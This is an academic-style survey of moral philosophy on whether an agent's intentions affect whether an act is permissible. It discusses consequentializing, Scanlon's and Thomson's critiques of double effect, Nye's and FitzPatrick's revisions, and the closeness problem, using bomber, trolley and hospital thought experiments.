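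Critics often call the recipe a gimmick, because anyone can use it to turn a list of forbidden acts into a list of bad outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers such as Portmore, who hope to find a true theory this way, compare their judgments about what people should do with their judgments about what people should prefer. They revise both until they fit together, rather than simply copying the rival theory's verdicts. For example, if they think a father would be right to turn his daughter in to the police but ought to prefer not turning her in, they must revise one of these judgments.

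This method needs judgments about preferences that don't already depend on judgments about right and wrong. We have such judgments about a drowning child, but less clearly about the two bombers. Someone who thinks the pilot should prefer 200 foreseen deaths to 200 intended ones probably thinks so because intending them is wrong. W. D. Ross similarly objected that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad only because breaking it is wrong. Portmore's supporters reply that people should blame themselves more for breaking one promise than for letting two other people break theirs. But we normally blame ourselves for things we think were wrong, so this reply also seems to rely on a judgment about wrongness.

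### What "good relative to an agent" means

Schroeder accepts that separate rankings have the right structure to forbid Franz's murder, but he asks what they are rankings *of*. Ordinary consequentialists rank outcomes by how good they are, which everyone more or less understands. Sen's followers rank them by how good they are "relative to" somebody, and Schroeder doesn't think this phrase has a clear meaning. He considers several possibilities:

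- It might mean "good *for* Franz". But keeping a promise or caring for a relative often makes a person worse off, so this ranking would forbid many of the sacrifices that morality requires.
- It might mean "good from Franz's point of view", in the sense that Franz sees it as good. But his own murder isn't really worse than two others, so the theory would forbid it only by relying on a mistake of his. Everyone else would have to make the same kind of mistake.
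- It might be a technical term, like "electron", which we understand only through the theory that uses it. In that case any other word would do just as well. Schroeder invents "Agent-Relative Orangeology", the theory that people should bring about whatever is most "orange-relative-to" them. He doubts that this explains anything better than a plain ban on murder does.

Sen's followers often say that their theory keeps consequentialism's most attractive idea, that it can never be wrong to bring about the best outcome. Schroeder argues that they can't keep this idea by changing what "best" means, just as an atheist doesn't become a believer by using the word "God" for a wristwatch and then saying that God exists.

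Portmore has a good answer to the question about meaning. He doesn't need the word "good", because he can say that one outcome ranks above another for Franz if Franz has decisive reason to prefer it. James Dreier, another defender of consequentializing, points out that it is fitting for each of two parents to prefer their own children's safety, and we understand this without technical terms. But the answer makes the theory less distinctive. As Benjamin Sachs has argued, a deontologist can use the same ranking and agree that people may always bring about the outcome they have most reason to prefer. To remain a consequentialist, Portmore has to add that these preferences are what make the act permissible.

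Hammerton tries to defend relative value itself by arguing that ordinary morality already includes it. Suppose Mark can either give his daughter the care she needs now, or neglect her now so that he can give her much more of the care she needs later. Hammerton thinks Mark should choose the option that gives her more care overall. Mark therefore has to maximise his own care for his daughter, not parental care in general, because he shouldn't neglect her to make three other parents look after their children. Hammerton argues that if morality requires someone to maximise something, that thing has moral value. If so, Mark's care for his daughter has value relative to Mark.

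The weak point is inferring the value from the requirement. A bankrupt may have a duty to repay his creditors as much as he can because he promised to, and we don't need to suppose that his repayments have a special value relative to him. Similarly, Mark's duty may come from the fact that he is the girl's father.

### Whether the theory undercuts its own motivation

Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, thinks that consequentializers face a problem even before they introduce relative value. In one of his examples, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. He distinguishes the *narrow* outcome of pushing the man, which is only what follows from the act, from the *broad* outcome, which also includes the act. The narrow outcome is one death instead of five. A consequentialist who wants to forbid pushing the man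 must therefore say that the act of killing is bad in itself.

Muñoz argues that someone who says agents may rank outcomes from their own position no longer has a good reason to be a consequentialist. He thinks the idea that we may always bring about the best outcome is compelling only if acting is nothing more than aiming to produce an outcome. He compares action with belief. If a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, the belief would have excellent results, but the money is the wrong kind of reason for believing it. Similarly, if some acts are responses to a promise or a right, good results may not be enough to justify breaking the promise or violating the right.

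He next argues that consequentializers can't hold that acting is only producing outcomes. He imagines a villain who can make people disappear at will, without moving. In one version, five people are about to disappear, and the villain can save them only by making a sixth person disappear. In the other, all six are about to disappear, and the villain can save either the five or the one. If the villain saves the five, both versions end with five people left and one gone. Anyone who thinks the villain acts worse in the first version, where he kills someone, is relying on a difference between the acts that their results don't explain.

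A consequentializer might answer that the broad outcomes do differ, since only the first contains a killing. Muñoz replies that the broad outcomes differ only because the acts do, so the outcomes can't be what makes the acts different.

This argument is less damaging to a consequentialist who counts intentions in the ranking. Muñoz describes a picture of action on which two acts can differ if they aim at different outcomes. The terror bomber aims to kill civilians and the tactical bomber aims to destroy a factory, so this consequentialist can tell the raids apart even if both have the same results. But it is unclear why someone who thinks the whole point of acting is to produce good outcomes should care what a pilot aimed to do when the results are the same.

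### Whether every action aims at a state of affairs

Hurley, in *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle*, rejects the view that every action aims to bring about a state of affairs. He thinks it seems plausible only because "bringing something about" has two meanings. In one, everything we do brings something about. If I keep a promise, I bring it about that I keep it, whatever my reasons were. In the other, I act *in order to* bring about a state of affairs, as when I donate to famine relief so that fewer people will starve. Hurley argues that philosophers slide from the first meaning, which is true of every action, to the second, which is true of only some. Someone who keeps a promise out of respect for a friend, for example, isn't doing it to bring about a state of affairs in which the promise is kept.

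One response, which Hurley finds in an early book by Nagel, is that keeping a promise is a "degenerate case" of promoting something, in which I promote my own act. Hurley thinks this makes keeping the promise both my goal and my means of achieving it. If my goal were only that I keep my promise, hypnosis or drugs might achieve it more reliably than trying to keep the promise. A consequentialist can answer that the valuable thing is keeping the promise for the right reasons. But if I already have good reasons to keep it, such as respect for my friend, I don't need a further reason to promote promise-keeping.

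Portmore defends this view by saying that everyone who acts intentionally has some aim, even if it is only to perform the act, as when someone runs for the sake of running. He therefore thinks it natural to suppose that our reasons for acting come from our reasons for wanting the world to go one way rather than another. Hurley's distinction weakens this argument, because a runner can aim to run without being moved by the thought that it would be good if a run took place.

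Hurley makes a related criticism of rankings that differ from person to person. If all reasons are reasons to bring about states of affairs, he asks, why should I try to minimise *my* broken promises and not broken promises in general? Christopher Howard makes a similar point with a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Howard thinks you should refuse because of the value of the person you would be using, but he argues that consequentializers have to appeal to your wish to keep your own hands clean.

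Portmore replies that your preference can itself come from the victim's value. You owe the sixth person respect, so you ought to prefer not to use that person as a mere means, and this preference lowers the killing in your ranking. That is a fair answer to the charge of self-indulgence. However, it starts from the same claim about respect that Korsgaard used to explain why the motorist mustn't twist the child's arm, and she didn't need a ranking to reach that verdict.

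### What the reply achieves

If agents may rank outcomes from their own position, critics can't say that consequentialists *have* to ignore intentions. Under Portmore's rule, the terror bomber's intention makes his act wrong. But the weight of 10 came from people who already thought that aiming at deaths is worse than foreseeing them. A consequentialist who disagrees can set the weight at 1, and nothing in the rule shows that this is a mistake. The disagreement about intention is now a disagreement about how to rank outcomes, which is no easier to settle, because defending a higher weight still requires an argument like Nagel's or Korsgaard's.

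Dreier welcomes a result like this. He thinks a moral theory and its consequentialist version are as alike as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit, so the contrast between consequentialists and their opponents isn't important. Seth Lazar consequentializes because a numerical ranking lets him use decision theory when the facts are uncertain. A ban on killing doesn't by itself determine whether Franz may take a 10 per cent risk of killing somebody to prevent a murder that is otherwise certain. With the scores in the table, the risk has an expected badness of 30 and the murder a badness of 100, so he may take the risk.

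This reply doesn't help someone who thinks the attack on the hiking trail was a worse thing to happen than the rockfall. The attacker's ranking now gives extra weight to the injury he intends, but the ranger intends neither injury, so her ranking still treats the two as equally bad.

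## The view that the deed decides, not the agent's state of mind

Deed-centred theorists hold that people may not injure one another without the right kind of justification, and that the attacker on the hiking trail has none. They don't judge acts by ranking outcomes, so they don't include anyone's intentions in such a ranking.

McMahan (2009) recalls in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that until about 1970 most moral philosophers thought an agent's intention could make an act impermissible. He says the first to attack this idea were consequentialists or close to it. Opponents of consequentialism such as Thomson and Scanlon later joined them. Between 2000 and 2007, when McMahan was an editor of *Ethics*, younger philosophers were submitting papers that dismissed the doctrine of double effect in a footnote, which McMahan thinks was too hasty.

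### A duty not to kill

Some deontologists hold that our duties are about actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a version that forbids killing innocent people, where a person kills only if their choice to act causes a death. Someone who plots a murder but never carries it out has not broken this duty, despite intending a death. But a driver who knowingly runs over and kills an innocent person has broken it, even if the death was only a side effect.

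Suppose a driver is hurrying to save five people from drowning, and a man lies trapped on the only road. His death would be a side effect, and saving five lives seems a serious enough reason for it, so double effect appears to allow the driver to go on. Nye, in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, finds driving over him about as abhorrent as pushing a man in front of a trolley. A duty not to kill explains why the driver must stop.

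The same duty would forbid the tactical bomber from attacking the munitions factory. Many people think he is permitted to attack it, so the duty needs exceptions. It also doesn't apply when someone merely lets a person die, and some ways of letting people die seem as bad as killing them.

### Three hospital cases

Scanlon (2000), in *Intention and Permissibility*, discusses three cases in which a hospital can save either one patient in Room A or five patients in Room B:

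- **Drug Shortage.** All six have the same fatal disease. The patient in Room A is sicker than the rest and would need the hospital's whole supply of a drug that could cure the other five.
- **Transplant.** The five need organs. The patient in Room A has come in for a check-up, and a doctor could give him a lethal injection instead of the inoculation he is expecting.
- **Drug/Transplant.** The five need organs, and the patient in Room A will die unless he gets a drug that the hospital has. If the doctor withholds it, his organs will save the five.

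In each case, five people live if one dies, so a consequentialist who counts only deaths will always save the five. Most people think the doctor may save the five in Drug Shortage but not in the other two cases. A duty not to kill explains the verdict on Transplant. But in Drug/Transplant, the doctor withholds a drug from the patient in Room A, exactly as in Drug Shortage. Scanlon points out that if we call withholding the drug "killing" in only one of these two cases, we are probably using the word because we already think the act is wrong.

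Defenders of double effect can explain the difference easily. In Drug Shortage the doctor foresees a death, while in Drug/Transplant the doctor withholds the drug *so that* the patient will die. Scanlon admits he found this explanation immediately appealing. He also shows that it doesn't depend on the special duties of doctors. Suppose a motorist hears on the radio that a car delivering urgent medicine to a patient has stalled nearby. The motorist may leave that car stalled in order to restart another that is taking medicine to five people, but may not leave it stalled so that the patient will die and five others can have his organs.

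Scanlon nevertheless gives a different explanation. He thinks a moral principle is a claim about which considerations count as reasons, including the exceptions it allows. When we face a new case, we ask which version of the principle nobody could reasonably reject. His argument about Drug/Transplant goes roughly as follows:

1. If we can easily prevent somebody's death, we must do so unless an exception applies.
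2. In Drug Shortage, five other people need the drug, and their need justifies an exception.
3. In Drug/Transplant, nobody else needs the drug. The five would benefit only because they could use the dead man's organs.
4. If we allowed an exception for that benefit, we would be treating people's bodies as resources on which everyone has an equal claim.
5. People could reasonably reject such a principle, because each person has a special authority over his or her own body.
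6. No exception applies, so the doctor must give the patient the drug.

None of these steps involves the doctor's aim. A doctor who couldn't be bothered to fetch the drug would act wrongly for the same reason as one who wanted the organs. Scanlon concedes that he has no full defence of the idea about bodies. He also notes that we can't ignore every benefit of injuring someone, since people may sometimes kill in self-defence.

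Jonathan Dancy's reply to Scanlon at the same symposium, *Intention and permissibility, II* (2000), concentrates on this account of principles. Dancy questions Scanlon's rejection of the standard view that principles forbid, permit and require actions. He also asks why Scanlon treats principles as conclusive, when they might only supply reasons that other reasons can outweigh, and how a principle can survive its exceptions. The last question matters a great deal in the hospital cases. Scanlon thinks we often can't state a principle precisely enough to apply it without judgment. If so, "there is no exception for organs" may only restate our verdict on Drug/Transplant.

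Nye objects that Scanlon's explanation covers too few cases. Suppose a hospital could cure a patient who has an old strain of a disease, but lets the disease run its course so that doctors can learn how to save five people with a new strain. This seems just as wrong, although nobody takes any organs. Scanlon could answer that the doctors would still be treating the patient's body as a resource, in this case for information. But as he extends the idea to more cases, it increasingly resembles a general rule against saving people by means of somebody else's death, which is what defenders of double effect wanted.

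### Deciding what to do and criticising what someone did

Scanlon thinks double effect is appealing because we use principles for two purposes. We use them to identify which considerations count for and against each option when we are deciding what to do. When we criticise someone afterwards, we ask whether that person gave those considerations the right weight.

Suppose a builder has promised to mend your roof on Friday and is then offered a better-paid job for the same day. If he takes the other job, you can criticise him for thinking the money justified letting you down. But if he asks beforehand why he shouldn't take it, you will say "because you promised", not "because you would be aiming at your own profit". The promise makes it wrong to take the other job, and his interest in the money only explains why he did wrong.

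Scanlon makes the same point about war, with an example he partly owes to Thomson. A commander asks the prime minister to approve a raid on a munitions plant. The raid will kill some civilians and probably weaken public support for the war. It would be very strange for the prime minister to reply that the answer depends on whether the commander intends the deaths or only foresees them. The prime minister needs to know what the raid will destroy, how many people it will kill and whether there is a less harmful alternative.

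Thomson gives the example of a doctor whose patient is dying in great pain. The only drug that will relieve the pain will also kill the patient, who wants to take it. The doctor dislikes the patient and relishes the thought that the injection will kill him. Thomson thinks the doctor has a serious moral fault but may still give the injection, since otherwise the patient would have to keep suffering until a doctor with better intentions came on duty. She argues that people who disagree confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the person who does it is bad.

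Scanlon thinks this diagnosis is nearly right. He borrows an objection from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who doubted that people who accept a death as a means are any worse than people who accept the same death as a side effect. Thomson's doctor seems bad because her ultimate end is to be rid of the patient. Scanlon therefore thinks the critical question is how well someone made a particular decision, not what their character is like as a whole.

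Defenders of double effect have several replies to these examples. Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, argues that the examples contain confounding factors. One may be the patient's consent, and another may be that death is arguably not bad for someone in so much pain. Scanlon noticed the second problem and thought that the raid example avoided it.

McMahan replies that a commander who wants to know whether a raid is permissible usually hasn't formed an intention yet, so it would be silly to tell him to inspect his intention. But someone who already wants to kill civilians may be asking whether he can act for that reason, and McMahan's answer is no. Richard Holton adds that temptation can corrupt people's judgment, so they may have to look at their motives to see whether they are keeping to an earlier resolution. He thinks this weakens Thomson and Scanlon's argument but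 doesn't by itself re-establish double effect.

Scanlon's approach also suggests testing whether an act would still be wrong without the bad intention. *Intention and (Im)permissibility (2007)*, a blog post, gives the example of a man who buys rat poison for a neighbour despite having good grounds to believe that the neighbour wants to kill his wife. Even if the man is merely negligent and doesn't want the wife to die, he shouldn't buy the poison. This doesn't show that a bad intention never matters, because in other cases, such as a proportionate raid on a munitions plant, most people would allow the act once the bad intention is removed.

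### Condemning terror bombing without mentioning intentions

Scanlon still has to explain why a pilot may not bomb houses to break the enemy's will to fight. In *Moral Dimensions*, he says that deadly force in war is permissible only if it can be expected to bring a military advantage, such as destroying weapons or enemy combatants. The harm to civilians must also be as small as possible and proportionate to that advantage. He denies that killing civilians counts as a military advantage just because it would shorten the war by demoralising the public. Bombing the houses is therefore unjustified, whatever the pilot is thinking. A raid that destroys a munitions plant and also demoralises the public is permissible only if destroying the plant would by itself justify the raid.

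In *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, Cavanaugh (2014) calls this restriction ad hoc. Winston Churchill and Arthur Harris, who directed Britain's bombing of German cities in the Second World War, saw the bombing mainly as a means of defeating the enemy. Cavanaugh suggests that the laws of war must keep forbidding attacks on civilians because armies find such attacks useful. If "military advantage" means only an advantage that armies may permissibly seek, Scanlon has assumed the conclusion he needs to prove.

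Scanlon could reply, as he did about organs, that civilians' lives aren't a resource for ending wars, so the benefits of killing them don't justify an exception. This is a better argument than one about the meaning of "military", but it again depends on whether the deaths themselves produce the benefit.

McMahan makes this clearer with a third bomber. The enemy country holds regular referendums on the war and surrenders automatically if support drops below a certain level. The bomber attacks a district full of the war's supporters, and the war ends because those voters are dead, not because anyone was frightened into surrendering. McMahan argues that gaining a military advantage is only a neutral step towards a just victory. If Scanlon lets a pilot kill civilians while taking that step, it is hard to see why he should forbid killing them when their deaths bring victory directly. Scanlon would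 have to answer that the deaths are a side effect in one case and a cause of victory in the other. McMahan doubts that this difference matters unless someone intends to use the deaths.

He also cites an example from Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen in which a pilot kills civilians to frighten enemy *soldiers* into deserting. The killing does bring a military advantage in the ordinary sense, so Scanlon's rule seems to permit it.

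Other critics of double effect accept more surprising conclusions. Bennett thought terror bombing might be permissible under the same conditions as tactical bombing, including a search for less lethal alternatives. Some philosophers would forbid both, which in practice leads to pacifism because modern armies can hardly fight without killing civilians. Thomson at first condemned terror bombing mainly because she thought it was almost always unnecessary. In 2008 she decided that a bystander may not even divert a trolley from five people towards one, and McMahan argues that this commits her to pacifism unless different moral principles apply in war.

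### When intentions matter after all

Scanlon accepts that intentions sometimes affect permissibility, and Lillehammer (2010) sorts these cases in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*. In some, the intention is evidence of what the agent will do next, as utilitarians also say. In others, people rely on one another's motives. If you start telling a close friend how you plan to win an election, and she intends to run for the same post, she should stop you. A friend who listens to your troubles while planning to turn them into a comic novel also wrongs you, even if he never writes it. People can also fake their motives, like someone who pretends to care about a rich relative's health in order to inherit.

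In Scanlon's view, the basic wrong in these cases is misleading people or taking advantage of their mistakes. You would not have confided in either friend if you had known the truth, and their intentions matter only because your trust depended on them.

Scanlon considers explaining Drug/Transplant in this way too. Patients let hospital staff cut and drug them because they expect the staff to be trying to make them better. A doctor who withholds a drug to get someone's organs would betray that understanding. But Scanlon thinks we can describe what patients expect without mentioning intentions. They expect that staff won't knowingly let a patient get worse because others would benefit. He also points out that the explanation doesn't cover the motorist, whom the patient waiting for medicine has never met.

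Intentions also affect what Scanlon calls the "meaning" of an act, which is the significance, for the agent and others, of the agent's willingness to do it for a particular reason. Lillehammer gives the example of a Mafioso who usually doesn't pay in restaurants but settles the bill one evening to show off. He acts permissibly because he pays what he owes, but he gives no thought to what he owes the owner. Scanlon thinks we blame people when we judge that their reasons have damaged their relationship with us and change our attitude towards them. The owner can therefore blame the Mafioso for his attitude without thinking that the Mafioso should have kept his money.

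An act's meaning sometimes helps make it impermissible. Scanlon thinks racial discrimination can be wrong partly because it expresses the view that some people are inferior. In his account, it is crucial that many people share this view, because the people regarded as inferior then lose access to important goods and opportunities.

Lillehammer replies that a single insult can be wrong too. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that you entered a talent contest and the judges turned away in disgust. The story is true and would have come out eventually, but I tell it purely to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks anyone who understands what humiliation is already knows why this is wrong and needs no deeper explanation. We can't always say that I made you worse off, because I may have bullied you so often that you no longer care.

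Scanlon could say that I had no good reason to expose you, so doing it would have been wrong even if I had merely been thoughtless. That answer works less well for Lillehammer's other example, in which someone asks to see your papers simply because he enjoys his power over you. If he had no other reason to check them, he lacked a justification. But if the rules required him to check everybody, he would be like Thomson's doctor, doing something permissible for a nasty reason. People who still think that he wronged you, and didn't merely reveal an ugly attitude, disagree with Scanlon about the main question.

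### The rescuer with a bad reason

The philosopher Barbara Herman also disagrees with Scanlon. Course notes from Pomona College report that she thinks we are obliged to have good motives, and that this would be silly if we couldn't control them. Scanlon argues that we don't control them in the relevant way, because we can choose what to do but not what to see as a reason for doing it.

Scanlon's example is a woman who could save a man she hates. She would be glad to see him die, but not yet, because his heir is her political opponent and would spend the inheritance on his campaign, so she saves the man. A defender of double effect might say that she should save him for a better reason. Scanlon replies that she doesn't see the force of any better reason and can't choose to see it, so she can only save him or let him die. If her bad reason made the rescue impermissible, we would have to tell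 her to let him die.

McMahan thinks Scanlon has chosen the wrong example. Keeping money from an opponent's campaign is not a wrongful aim, and double effect doesn't require people to act for the best possible reason. Someone who refrains from stealing only because he is afraid of prison also acts permissibly.

A case of Thomson's is harder for McMahan. Alfred buys what he thinks is poison to kill his sick wife, but it is the only cure for her illness. McMahan says it would be impermissible for Alfred to give it to her *in order to kill her*. Yet if the medicine is so rare and expensive that nobody can demand it from him, McMahan would encourage Alfred to give it to her and let him keep believing it is poison. He argues that we are mainly responsible for our own intentions, and that her life matters much more than keeping Alfred from wrongdoing. This is consistent, but it means that we should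 sometimes urge people to act impermissibly.

McMahan also attacks the link between permissibility and choice. Someone might be able to save a stranger with almost no sacrifice but have nothing to gain by it. The only reason to act is the stranger's need, which this person doesn't see as a reason. If people can't choose to act on a reason they don't see, this person can't choose to save the stranger. On Scanlon's account, letting the stranger die then seems not to be impermissible, which is absurd.

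Cavanaugh replies to the case of the woman and her political opponent. He argues that defenders of double effect are advising people who can respond to good reasons, and that Scanlon's own theory asks what people could reasonably reject if they had suitable motives. He compares the woman to "Robynne Hood", who helps the poor for the right reason but can do so only by stealing. If we tell Robynne not to steal, we tell her to stop acting for a good reason. Cavanaugh says that, by Scanlon's logic, we should then stop judging acts as permissible or impermissible. He thinks neither argument works. But the two cases aren't very alike, because few people would hesitate to tell Robynne not to act on her good motive, whereas a man would die if we told the woman not to act on her bad one.

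Cavanaugh's better reply comes from Aquinas's example of someone who is obliged to give alms but is set on doing so out of vanity. Giving would be a sin of vanity and not giving would break the law, but they can avoid both by giving up the vain intention. Cavanaugh would tell the woman to save the man, and call her act permissible, even obligatory, but also wrong and defective.

So defenders of double effect needn't tell anybody to let the man die. Scanlon can accept almost all of this, since he agrees that she should save the man and that something is wrong with the way she decided to do it. He and Cavanaugh disagree mainly about whether the act itself is flawed or only her reasoning.

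### Kinds of act and possible intentions

In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, William FitzPatrick (2003) concedes that Thomson's doctor may give the injection, and defends double effect by distinguishing types of act from tokens. Bombing a munitions plant near some houses is a type of act, and a particular pilot's raid on a particular night is a token of it. On his version, an act is permissible if acts of that type have an adequate justification, meaning a worthy enough end that someone could pursue in this way without intending anything illicit as a means.

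A vengeful pilot who bombs the plant to kill the people next door therefore acts permissibly, though badly, because a good pilot could fly the same mission to destroy the plant. A terror raid on houses with no plant nearby is different because it can help win the war only by harming the people in them, so even a good pilot who acted on that justification would have to aim at harming them.

In *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, Frugé (2019) argues that this version leads to a contradiction. If a possible good intention is enough to make an act permissible, a possible bad intention should be enough to make it impermissible. The vengeful pilot's raid could be carried out with either intention, so it would be both permissible and impermissible. Frugé sees no reason to give the good intention priority. The bad one is no more remote a possibility, since the pilot actually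 has it. And if possible good intentions reveal reasons for an act, possible bad ones should equally reveal reasons against it.

FitzPatrick convincingly answers that one adequate justification is enough to permit an act, and a bad reason for doing the same thing doesn't cancel it. Someone could repay a debt as part of a plan to ruin another person, but that is no objection to repaying debts. Frugé's mirror principle would forbid nearly everything, because almost any act could serve a malicious plan.

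The answer brings FitzPatrick close to Scanlon. Both say that the actual pilot's aims don't affect whether he may fly, and that a raid needs a justification that doesn't depend on harming civilians. FitzPatrick finds that justification by asking what a good agent would intend, while Scanlon tries to find it without mentioning intentions.

### Nye's double effect without intentions

Nye thinks that what matters is how the benefits come about. In his version of the trolley case, a utilitarian called Alastair is creeping up on the large man, ready to push him onto the track to save the five, and you could shout a warning. If morality forbade only pushing people, you could keep quiet and let Alastair push him. Nye thinks that following such a rule would mean caring more about keeping yourself blameless than about the man. Keeping quiet would be just as wrong if a moving steel rod were about to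 push him, so Alastair's wrongdoing can't explain why it is wrong.

He then argues that a concern with intentions is self-absorbed in the same way. Suppose you are going to save five swimmers, and your rival will drown because you can't save him as well. Mind-readers will save a child from being killed if and only if you save the five partly *so that* your rival dies. Nye assumes for the sake of argument that you can choose your intentions. Since your rival dies either way, he calls it monstrous to let the child be killed to keep your own intentions pure.

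On his version of double effect, a benefit counts for much less in favour of an act if it comes at somebody else's expense. He takes this structure from Dancy's later work on reasons. If you promised under duress to go to the shop, the duress weakens your reason to go without giving you a reason to stay at home. Similarly, the fact that a death would be useful weakens the case for letting it happen without being an extra reason to prevent it.

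Nye doesn't give a formula, but we can illustrate the idea by counting each life as 1 and multiplying any benefit that comes at another person's expense by 0.1.

| Choice | Case for letting one person die | Case for saving that person | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save five swimmers or one | 5 | 1 | may save the five |
| Let the large man fall, or warn him | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 1 | must warn him |
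| Withhold the drug in Drug/Transplant, or give it | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 1 | must give the drug |
| Save two swimmers or one, whose organs would save three other people | 2 + (3 × 0.1) = 2.3 | 1 | may save the two |

The last case shows why Nye discounts the benefit rather than counting its origin against the act. If it were wrong in itself to let useful deaths happen, you might be allowed to save the two swimmers only if the other man's organs were of no use to anyone.

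Unlike Scanlon's argument about bodies, Nye's rule also covers doctors who watch a patient die to learn about a disease. But Nye has to give up the usual verdict on tactical bombing. He thinks knowingly killing civilians beside a factory is also hard to justify, and that most people excuse it because real attacks of this kind are less certain to kill and more likely to do good. He also needs an exact account of when a benefit comes at someone's expense, but he offers only promising suggestions.

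A further difficulty is that people can be wrong about how a benefit will come about. McMahan imagines a bomber who destroys a military facility, expecting the damage to win the war. But the enemy surrenders first, out of terror at the civilian deaths. McMahan finds it hard to believe that this unexpected route to victory could make the raid impermissible. Nye distinguishes what the facts justify from what someone's evidence justifies. Suppose you let one man drown to rescue what look like five other swimmers. The five turn out to be robots, but the dead man's organs then save five patients. The facts didn't justify letting him drown, but your evidence did, and Nye wouldn't blame you.

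### The attacker and the quarry owner

Deed-centred theorists avoid part of the original complaint against consequentialism. A utilitarian who counted only pain would recommend breaking one person's leg to prevent two other people's legs from being broken, whereas Scanlon can say that the benefit to two people doesn't justify injuring a third.

They are closer to the utilitarian when neither harm has a justification. Suppose a quarry owner sets off an explosion to save an hour, knowing that a stone will break a hiker's leg. For Scanlon, this act and the attacker's are both impermissible because nothing justifies the injury, and the attacker's cruelty adds nothing to that verdict. Scanlon can say that the attacker's act has a worse meaning and that his victim has more to resent. That may satisfy people who mainly want to condemn the attacker more severely, but not those who think his cruelty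 is part of what made the act wrong.

McMahan also argues that some deed-centred theorists rely on a distinction with the same weakness they find in double effect. The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that nothing affecting the terror bomber's victims depends on his intention, since the tactical bomber would have killed them anyway. McMahan replies with a case in which an enemy is about to murder a man. You could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you are permitted to let him die. Then you realise that the murderer might damage the man's organs, which could save several other people. You shoot the man in the head before the murderer can kill him, and the recoil breaks your bones.

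Most people think you may not do this, although the man dies at about the same time either way. To explain why, Kamm and Thomson would have to appeal to the distinction between killing someone and letting him die. But that distinction concerns what you do, and it makes the man no worse off. If it can make an act impermissible, they can't reject intention just because it makes no difference to the victim. Nye doesn't rely on this distinction, but he would find it hard to condemn the shooting, because he accepts that killing someone who was about to die anyway may not harm that person.

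None of this gives the ranger on the hiking trail much reason to prevent the attack rather than the rockfall. Nye thinks we may save 1,001 people from a natural disaster rather than 1,000 from a murderer. McMahan believes that intentions can make acts wrong, and he allows that a murder may be a somewhat worse event than an accidental death. Yet he would prevent 100 accidental deaths and one broken leg rather than 100 murders.

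## Telling intended harm from foreseen harm

People who think that an intention can make an act wrong need a way to find out what someone intends. So far we have stipulated that the terror bomber aims at the deaths of civilians while the tactical bomber only foresees them. But the terror bomber could deny that he aims at their deaths, and it is surprisingly hard to prove him wrong.

Philippa Foot used a story about potholers to show why intended harm can be hard to tell from foreseen harm. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) treat the story as a classic in *Quinn on Double Effect*. A fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping his companions behind him while flood water rises. His head is outside, so he would survive the flood. The others blow him up with a stick of dynamite to get out, and then say that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought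 that defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse. They would say that his death is so close to what the potholers were aiming at that it counts as part of their aim. But she also thought they would struggle to say how close is close enough, a difficulty called the closeness problem.

### Civilians who only need to seem dead

In *Morality and Consequences*, published in *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values* (1981), Jonathan Bennett looked for a question that would separate the two bombers. He proposed asking each pilot whether he would have been less likely to fly if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on what else we suppose the pilot to believe:

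- If we change only that one belief, the terror bomber still thinks the raid will lower morale and the tactical bomber still thinks it will destroy the factory. Both would fly.
- If we also change everything each pilot would infer, neither would fly. The terror bomber would infer that morale will hold. The tactical bomber, who thinks he can't destroy the factory without killing its neighbours, would infer that the factory will survive.
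- If we change only what each pilot thinks would *result* from there being no deaths, the terror bomber would stay at home and the tactical bomber would fly. Lower morale is a result of the deaths, but the destruction of the factory isn't.

Only the third version separates the two pilots. Asking which of them would be glad to hear of the deaths doesn't work, because both would be, the terror bomber because the deaths will frighten people and the tactical bomber because they are evidence that his bombs fell in the right place. Bennett couldn't see why it should matter morally whether a pilot's hopes depend on what follows from the deaths or on what must have come before them.

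He then showed that his own test gives absurd results. Suppose a politician breaks up a trade union so that it can't call a strike in December. He knows the union will never recover, but he would have done the same if he had expected it to recover in January. The test implies that he intends to put the union out of action for a month and merely foresees that it will be gone for good.

The terror bomber can say the same about the civilians. He needs their bodies to be "inoperative" long enough for everyone to believe they are dead and for the war to end sooner. If they all came back to life afterwards, his plan would have worked just as well. By Bennett's test, he intends them to seem dead for a long time and only foresees that their condition will be permanent. Similarly, an arsonist intends a building to be in ashes only until the insurance company pays.

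Pointing out that death is irreversible doesn't help. If a pilot intended everything that was certain to follow from what he intended, the tactical bomber would intend the deaths too. We also can't assume that anyone who intends the first part of an irreversible change intends all of it, because the politician intends only the first month.

Bennett concluded that the idea of an intended means is good enough for everyday talk but not for the foundations of a moral theory. Anscombe had dismissed worries about borderline cases by saying that we can tell day from night despite twilight. But Bennett's cases aren't borderline, since terror bombing is the standard example of intended killing. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, says that if people intend only what their plans strictly need, double effect becomes "limitlessly permissive".

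### Quinn's test of involvement

Warren Quinn tried to draw the distinction without relying on closeness. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) calls agency *direct* when an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they are harmed through it. The terror bomber may not strictly intend any deaths, but he certainly intends the civilians to be caught in an explosion, and the explosion kills them. The potholers intend to blast the fat man out of the way, and that kills him. The tactical bomber's purpose doesn't depend on involving the people near the factory, so his agency is indirect.

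Quinn thought that direct agency needs a stronger justification because it treats the victims as available for the agent's purposes. Korsgaard condemns the motorist who twists the child's arm for a similar reason. On Quinn's account, the act is worse because of how it treats the victims, rather than because the agent aims at harm.

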